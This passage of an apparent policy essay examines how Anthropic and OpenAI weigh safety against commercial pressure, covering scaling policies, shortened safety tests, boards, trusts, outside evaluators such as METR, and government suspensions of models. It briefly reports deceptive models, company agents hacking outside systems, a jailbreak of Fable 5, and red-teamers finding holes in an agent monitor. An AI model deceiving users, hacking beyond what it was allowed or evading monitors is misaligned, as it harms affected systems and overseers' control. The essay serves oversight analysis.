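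- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Promises like these can work in the two-company game. If each company commits to test as long as the other does, neither can win by skipping the tests. But each needs to know what the other is doing, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information. The first promise also requires a clear lead, and Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A single careless competitor would release Anthropic from the second promise.

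Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses' crew tied him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

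The critics have the stronger argument. Competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and a promise to pause regardless of rivals is only useful if the company keeps it when rivals don't pause. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would make the world less safe. But not pausing alone is also best for its business, so outsiders can't tell from its argument which consideration decided the matter. In April, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. It used that freedom in November to delay training its next model, but under the new policy, going ahead would not have broken a promise.

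### OpenAI's rival clause and shorter tests

OpenAI's framework also depends on competitors, but it lets the company relax its safeguards when a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must stay more protective than that rival, but it could do so and still be careless if the rival is very careless. OpenAI also judges for itself how much the change would add to the risk. The most useful condition is that it must announce the change, because outsiders can then object. The clause could also encourage a rival to be careful if it expects OpenAI to respond to weak safeguards by weakening its own, though a rival that is ahead and wants to stay there may not care.

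Competition can also shorten tests without any change to the written rules. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week before its May launch, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to test its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One of GPT-4's testers said that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

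Both reports are old and describe much weaker models than those of late 2026. OpenAI's reply is also partly convincing, since an automated test can do in hours what once took a person weeks. But automation mostly speeds up tests for dangers that someone has already thought of. The discovery two months into GPT-4's testing suggests that people also need time to find dangers no one has thought of yet.

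### What is at stake financially

Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is about $1.3 billion a week. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of this revenue came from customers' use of its models, and a smaller part from subscriptions. A model that Anthropic keeps internal therefore earns it very little directly.

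The company has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. At the third quarter's rate it would take in $68 billion over those months, before paying its staff or anything else. It therefore has to keep growing or use up its savings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that growth had just slowed and that the company had gone back to an operating loss. (Its much larger net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months includes a $94 billion accounting adjustment, so it is a poor measure of the business.)

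Anthropic can still afford a short delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash at $131 billion. If holding back a model for six weeks cost Anthropic 10 percent of its sales, it would lose nearly $800 million, or less than 1 percent of that cash. A long delay would be much more expensive, because customers could move to a rival while the company kept paying for computers.

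On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic explains that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to value the shares less. But the duty leaves managers plenty of room to favor either profit or safety, and the prospectus does not promise investors or the public that safety will come first.

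Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. But a month later, Anthropic announced that it was unilaterally delaying its next model. The company was therefore more willing to slow down than he had inferred from the prospectus, at least for six weeks.

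Anthropic's behaviour shortly before the listing is harder to interpret. In September, as it prepared to publish its prospectus, Anthropic said safeguards on its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often and, for some users, cybersecurity sessions about 60 percent less often. At the same time, OpenAI, which was at an earlier stage of going public, was warning customers that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might stop legitimate work. Axios called Anthropic's tone commercially friendly.

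Fewer interruptions could mean that Anthropic had made its filters more accurate or more lenient. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests now get through, as well as how many harmless ones the filters no longer stop.

### Can companies race to the top?

Companies have sometimes held back models despite commercial pressure. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to be much better at working alone. Neither company has published an estimate of the sales it lost.

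Anthropic has also lost business over its terms of sale. It refused terms that would have let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a risk to national security. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. The dispute is good evidence that the company will sometimes accept a large loss for a principle, although it did not concern whether to release a model.

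Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Many of the people Anthropic hires have turned down other AI companies, and he asks them to tell those companies which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the press.

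Some evidence beyond his own account supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies later added filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. Other causes, such as government pressure, may have contributed.

In the two-company game, a company would test only if a good reputation were worth more than 45 to it. A reputation worth 10 could be enough for it to publish a safety framework or install a cheap filter, but not to give up first place. The race to the top should therefore spread inexpensive practices much better than long delays. Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguards fits this pattern. It applies only when the safeguards would cost Anthropic no more than they cost the competitor, and it does not require a delay.

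Amodei admits that his strategy involves a tradeoff, because a company that leads its rivals has more influence over them but also makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic could race to the top from second place, as Amodei concedes, without pushing the frontier forward so hard. He also worries that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, which may give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much those practices matter to applicants.

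I find Mowshowitz's first objection more convincing than his second. Even exaggerated praise can lead a rival to adopt a good practice, but a faster race leaves everyone less time to make new practices work. Rivals that copy Anthropic's promises may also drop them when Anthropic does. After the February rewrite, some critics asked why any other company should commit to a pause that Anthropic would not.

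### Is restraint just marketing?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling customers how powerful it is. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and the agreement could be enforced. Anthropic would not have to slow its own work unless others accepted the proposal.

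The November delay was a costlier step, but investors seemed to like it. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. At the $965 billion valuation Bloomberg gave in June, a 7 percent rise would be worth about $68 billion, far more than any plausible loss from a six-week delay.

This doesn't show that Anthropic delayed the model to raise its share price. Its managers could not have been sure how investors would react. Some investors may have thought that the delay made an accident or harsh regulation less likely, and others may have taken it as a sign that Anthropic had a comfortable lead. Rumours that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed, also spread over the weekend and may have moved the price. But the rise does make the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice. If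 investors reward the next delay as well, managers will learn that delays of this length are good for the share price.

Marketing explains the Mythos Preview case fairly well, because a model that can break into almost anything sounds impressive, and many security companies wanted access. It explains the GPT-6.1 Astra case poorly, because few customers would want an assistant from a company known for deceptive models. It also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic moved staff from building models to safety work, since an announcement alone would have been cheaper.

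Another suspicion is that a company holds back a model because it lacks the computing power to run it. This is plausible in general. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that if new data centres arrive late, Anthropic has to limit use, delay new customers or buy more expensive computing power elsewhere. Restricting a large model to a few partners would save computing power, and the company would look better citing safety than admitting to a shortage.

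But a company short of computers could charge more or limit how much each customer uses. It would have no particular reason to choose security specialists and maintainers of critical software as its first customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A shortage is harder to rule out for the November delay. Training a new model takes many computers, which Anthropic could instead use to serve customers while it waits. A shortage and worry about the model could also both contribute to a delay, because a worried company will find it easier to wait if it needs the computers for something else.

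### What would show a company's motives?

A decision reveals something about a company's motives only when safety and profit favor different choices, and outsiders often can't tell whether they did. People within a company may also support the same decision for different reasons. A safety researcher may want a delay because the model is deceptive, a finance director because computers are scarce, and a chief executive for both reasons. Mowshowitz adds that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic's decisions in ways that are not obvious from outside.

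*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's plans to go public, gives the example of 12 June, when the US government ordered the company to suspend its two most powerful models. The essay points out that to a customer this looked much like a voluntary pause. It suggests checking whether a pause covers building the next model or only withdraws the last one, and whether it begins before or after release.

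A company's motives for delaying a release matter little to the people the delay protects. A hospital is equally safe whether the company withheld the model out of caution or for publicity. But knowing the motives helps others predict what the company will do when a delay becomes very expensive, and decide how much to rely on its promises until then. Records from the time of the decision would be better evidence of those motives than anything its executives say afterwards.

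| What to record | Points to caution | Points to commercial convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the hold | A specific failed test or missing safeguard, written down when the hold begins | A vague reason, or one that changes later |
| Expected cost | Managers forecast a substantial loss and accepted it | Managers expected little loss, or a gain |
| Use of computers and staff | Much of both went to safety work | Both went to serving customers or to another model |
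| End of the hold | The test passed or the safeguard worked | New computers arrived, or a rival released a model |
| Requests for delay | Managers usually agreed, even before important launches | Managers agreed only when waiting was cheap |

A company's record of requests to delay a release is probably the most important evidence of how commercial pressure affects its decisions, and the hardest to get. The public hears about the models a company holds back, but rarely hears when a reviewer asks for another month and managers refuse. A company that agreed to two requests out of three would deserve more trust than one that agreed to two out of 20, though each would have announced two delays.

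Companies could not publish all of these records immediately, since a sales forecast would help their competitors. But they could show them to outside evaluators, or publish a hash of each record on the day of the decision and the record itself a year later. Anthropic already publishes a hash first and the document later for its reports of software flaws. Either way, nobody could rewrite the reasons once the result was known.

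Anthropic may extend its current delay beyond January. If a rival releases a clearly better model in the meantime, and Anthropic still waits while its customers leave and its share price falls, it will be much harder to argue that the delay was for show.

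## Can boards, trusts and outside evaluators stop a release?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order the company not to release a model. No other body outside management at OpenAI or Anthropic has such a clear power. Neither the committee nor any other body in the table is publicly known to have stopped a release.

| Body | Power over a release | What it learns, and when | Who appoints it |
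|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can demand safeguards or halt the release | Management briefs it on the safety tests of major models before release | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation |
| Anthropic's board | Can overrule or replace the chief executive | Gets each Risk Report after two executives have approved it | Stockholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
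| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects directors; must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Gets the same reports at the same time as the board | The sitting trustees choose their successors |
| METR, as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic | None, but it can publish its findings | Sees internal data and tools while it works there | METR chooses its staff; Anthropic decides whether to let METR in |

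### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Dismissing a chief executive is a much greater power than delaying a model. The directors were legally entitled to do it, and investors had no vote.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

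A board's legal power is therefore of little use if the staff and the main investor can take the company's work elsewhere. But a board that holds back one model would probably meet less resistance, because it would not be removing a popular chief executive and could point to a failed test. OpenAI's 2023 board gave its staff almost no explanation for dismissing its chief executive. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that worries about product safety had not caused it, so the episode doesn't directly show whether a board can stop a dangerous release.

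The old board also knew too little. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which would have left it no chance to stop the release.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee got its current powers when the company restructured in October 2025. Because a charity controlled OpenAI, the company needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, to accept the change. Both set conditions for doing so. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new for-profit company and can appoint and remove its directors. The committee stayed part of the foundation.

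Under those agreements, the committee can require OpenAI to add safeguards or halt a release, even if the capability thresholds, which OpenAI writes itself, would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and see what its directors see. When the company's directors decide safety or security questions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its stockholders' profits.

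These powers are strong on paper, but the committee isn't fully independent. The nonprofit's board chooses the committee's members, and most of that board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. The committee also relies heavily on management for information, and it cannot act on safety warnings that nobody passes on. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

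Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company had dealt with a problem. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders can't tell whether it demanded the limits on hacking that came with GPT-6 Astra or approved the model without objection. The committee could publish the number of releases it has delayed without revealing anything about the models.

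### Anthropic's trust after the stock listing

The Long-Term Benefit Trust would take longer to stop a release. Its trustees, who own no shares in Anthropic, elect some of the company's directors and can remove them. Anthropic designed the trust so that it would eventually elect a majority of the board. But these directors have the same duties as any others and don't take orders from the trustees. To stop a release that the executives wanted, the trustees would normally have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to overrule the executives. By then customers might already have the model, especially since Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to notify the trust about a model released between Risk Reports.

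The trust can act more quickly by withholding approval from a Risk Report that depends heavily on marginal risk, but Anthropic can avoid needing that approval by making a different argument.

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, which could weaken the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and called this a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. While the company was private, its stockholders were mostly founders, staff and investors who had known about the trust when they bought in. If the provision survived the listing, funds that bought the shares only for profit may gain a say, depending on how many votes the traded shares carry. Listing also benefits the public, because a listed company has to disclose changes to its charter promptly, so stockholders could not quietly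 strip the trust of its right to elect directors.

### Who can enforce a public benefit duty?

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors have to balance profit against other people's interests and a stated public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty, and together they must own at least 2 percent of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's June valuation of $965 billion, 2 percent was worth about $19 billion, so its listing cut the stake needed to sue to $2 million. A hospital attacked by someone using Claude still can't sue under this law, though it might have other claims.

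Stockholders would also find it hard to win a lawsuit. A court will normally accept the directors' decision if they were properly informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something no sensible person would approve. Most arguable releases and delays would pass that test. Public benefit corporation status helps most with delays. If Anthropic's directors hold back a profitable model for six months, stockholders can sell their shares, but they probably can't get a court to call the delay a breach of duty.

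Benefit corporation status therefore allows a board to be cautious but doesn't require it to be. A company can also give up the status. CNBC reported in August 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had done so by May 2024. OpenAI would find that harder because of its agreements with the two attorneys general. They can also go to court to protect the nonprofit's mission, which makes them more plausible enforcers than any stockholder.

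### Testing by outsiders

Outside evaluators can find problems that a company's own staff have missed. METR says that in an exercise published in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had earlier done the same at Anthropic.

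Both companies give these evaluators access voluntarily. An evaluator who concluded that a model was too dangerous could tell the company and perhaps the public, but no publicly known law or contract would require the company to delay the release. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it never meant to claim it was "providing meaningful oversight or accountability".

Tests just before a release can also come too late, because the company may already have announced a date and its staff may have been using the model for weeks. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage the risk, because a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company.

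Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve both problems. They work inside the company, with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

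### What Anthropic has done since September

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consultancy, would evaluate its models and safeguards. On 15 October, Anthropic added in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to get employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

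Six METR employees got company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove certain kinds of sensitive information from what they publish, and it decides what qualifies. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

METR had already been working inside Anthropic since 12 August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that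 AI caused most of this acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

The main measurement behind this was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

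Such questions are hard for anyone else to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and list much of the evidence it wasn't allowed to discuss. If it hadn't been allowed to say that evidence was redacted, readers might have assumed they were seeing all of it.

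Anthropic sometimes cuts less. METR said that cuts to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The report was a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies will want to hide more as evaluators look more closely at how they build their models.

A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic for the full text in late November. Anthropic refused on 4 December in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), who conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets but asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's request is reasonable. Anthropic's stated reason concerns what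 rivals might learn, which would justify refusing a confidential copy only if Anthropic thought the committee might leak it.

### Is METR independent enough?

METR's best work at Anthropic concerned the threshold of a twofold speed-up in the company's research from AI. In its public Risk Report for August, Anthropic said the speed-up was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

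METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public could learn how uncertain Anthropic was only from someone who had read both versions of the risk report.

METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. In its original review of the February Risk Report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to account for them. METR influenced Anthropic's argument but not the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on sale for three months when METR published the review in May.

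Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

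The objection about authority is correct, and the one about staff is at least plausible, since two and a half people can't follow everything at a company of thousands. The objection about independence is weaker than when Gyges made it in September, because METR has since published a conclusion about the threshold that Anthropic can't have welcomed. But friendship could still affect how hard an evaluator presses or which problems it looks for.

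Money is another possible source of influence. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, though Anthropic gives METR free use of its models. In August METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. It could therefore probably survive financially after a dispute with any one company, but it would lose the access that company provides.

The consultancy Accenture has more to lose, because it earns money by helping other businesses use AI and in 2025 announced a partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Anthropic has written that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, though it admits there is no settled system for funding them. An honest consultant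 might manage this conflict of interest well, but outsiders should trust an unfavourable finding from Accenture more than a favourable one.

### The White House accord

The US government has backed outside evaluation without giving evaluators any power. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a text of about one page. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

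1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
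4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer is the most useful because it lets evaluators reach the board without going through the managers they are assessing. How much it helps depends on who controls the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace any director. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes the power to stop a release.

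The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so the government can't fine a company that ignores it. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and according to the text, it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu reports that Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

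The signatures still have some value. A company that has publicly promised an outside audit will find it awkward to refuse one, and investors in a listed company may be able to sue if it misleads them about whether it had one. But a company could comply fully with the accord and still release a model that its auditor, internal team and board committee all considered dangerous.

### Making it clear who can say no

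In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose three things a company could publish on its own, without slowing down or revealing how its models work. The first is a governance map showing who can stop what. The second is a register of important decisions, which the company has to fill in before it acts. The third is a record of how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.

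| Publication | What it contains | What it would reveal about a known case | How a company could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance map | Who can stop training, a release or a running agent, who can override them, and who must hear of an override | Who, if anyone, could have overruled OpenAI's safety committee on GPT-6 Astra | Describe a power that nobody has ever tested |
| Decision register | The evidence, the objections, who decided, whether they could still reverse the decision, and what happened next | Whether anyone opposed releasing GPT-6 Astra after it reached the "Critical" level, and who overruled them | Leave out the earlier decisions that made the release almost inevitable |
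| Two clocks | The time from the start of training until the model is ready, and the time taken by a review defined in advance | Whether anyone finished checking one Claude model before the next came out | Start the first clock late, or define an easy review |

Only a summary of the register would be public. The summary would name the person who made the decision but not those who objected, so a junior employee could oppose a release without being named publicly. The evidence would go to an outside supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge a decision by what people knew at the time, because a manager who expects blame for every bad outcome will choose the option that is easiest to defend.

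The register would be the most valuable of the three because it would record the delays a company refuses as well as those it agrees to. For Google's Bard, it would also have preserved the reviewers' recommendation.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a long review can be poor and a short one excellent, and that checking a model needn't take less time than training it. They are more concerned with what they call review debt, the unanswered questions about one model that a company carries into the next. METR's review of Anthropic's August report is an example. It covered the models of 15 July and appeared 16 weeks later, on 5 November. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in the meantime, and it released Mythos 5.2 four days after the review. METR was working on a larger study at the same time, so this isn't a proper measurement, but it suggests that outside checks can fall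 a whole generation behind.

OpenAI's own checks were similarly slow before the attack on Hugging Face. Its engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

Rosenbacke and colleagues don't think publication is enough, and eventually want a supervisor inside each company who can halt training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set level of ability, and agents running outside a sealed test environment. All the companies would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no company could cut off its own supervisor's funding. The proposal is based on banking, where supervisors can move from a question to a warning to an order. Such powers can sometimes begin without a law. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that inspected its members and could suspend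 or expel them.

The clearing house could hurt a bank by expelling it, but no group of AI companies can yet do much to a member that leaves. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company could withdraw from its contract just when a stop would cost it the most. Cloud providers, insurers and large customers could make withdrawal harder by dealing only with supervised companies. A supervisor may also be too timid. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

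The evidence for the whole proposal is thin. The proposal rests on theories of governance and 50 older practices, from referees to quarantine, and Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that none of the theories shows that their measures will work. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for this kind of decision review. But the first three measures are cheap, and a company that tried them for a year would find out whether they changed any decisions.

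Anthropic could also test a stop on a small scale. It already plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. It could let METR extend that wait once, by another 14 days, if METR gave its reasons in writing to the board. A mistaken extension would delay Anthropic's use of one model for research by two weeks, much less than the six weeks by which it has already delayed training.

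## Should governments decide?

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day. The government had in effect withdrawn a release, whereas no board or outside evaluator is publicly known to have ever stopped one.

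### The order against Fable 5

The order was an export control, a type of rule that governments normally use to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. It covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American customers could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that no earlier government action had cut off general access to a model. (In 2023, an order from Italy's privacy regulator had led OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT for about four weeks, but only in Italy.)

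The government feared that attackers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to do so and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an attack. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

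Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so governments would halt almost all new releases if they recalled models over narrow jailbreaks.

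If those tests are right, the order protected almost nobody, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic ran the tests itself, though, and on the first evening officials could not be sure that Amazon had found only a small weakness. Their uncertainty might justify switching a model off for a few days while specialists studied the report, but 18 days is harder to justify.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and some users soon complained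 that the model had become worse.

Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards were grounds for a shutdown.

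### Was the order retaliation?

Critics had reason to doubt the government's motive, because it was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March, a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of the company as a security risk, ruling that it was retaliation for protected speech, according to PPC Land (2026). But an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

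Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. This could mean that officials were worried and gave an order only after their requests failed, or that they were punishing a company that had refused them again.

The strongest evidence of unfair treatment is that the government left other models alone, although Anthropic says they could do the same thing. Other evidence points away from retaliation. The warning came from Amazon, which had little to gain from a shutdown because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells its models. The government lifted the order once Anthropic had a fix, and it soon asked OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel, to limit a release too.

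So the public evidence does not establish that the order was retaliation. But the government had not published a standard that Fable 5 failed, so even an honest official could not easily show that the order was fair.

### The June executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump created a much gentler arrangement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks. The agency's director uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models".

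Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to select those partners. Under the order's own terms, nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licence or approval.

An earlier draft of the order had allowed up to 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that some industry officials wanted only 14. According to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

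Thirty days is long enough for many hacking tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run through the AI Security Institute's hardest simulation took less than six hours. It is too short for a study like METR's at Anthropic, which took 11 weeks. The order also covers only hacking, so a model would not qualify for review because it might help make a biological weapon or because it deceives its users, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

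In January 2025 Trump had revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the new order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

After the Fable order, OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6. It had wanted to release the model openly, but agreed when officials asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this formalised government approval for releases, and that OpenAI must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic.

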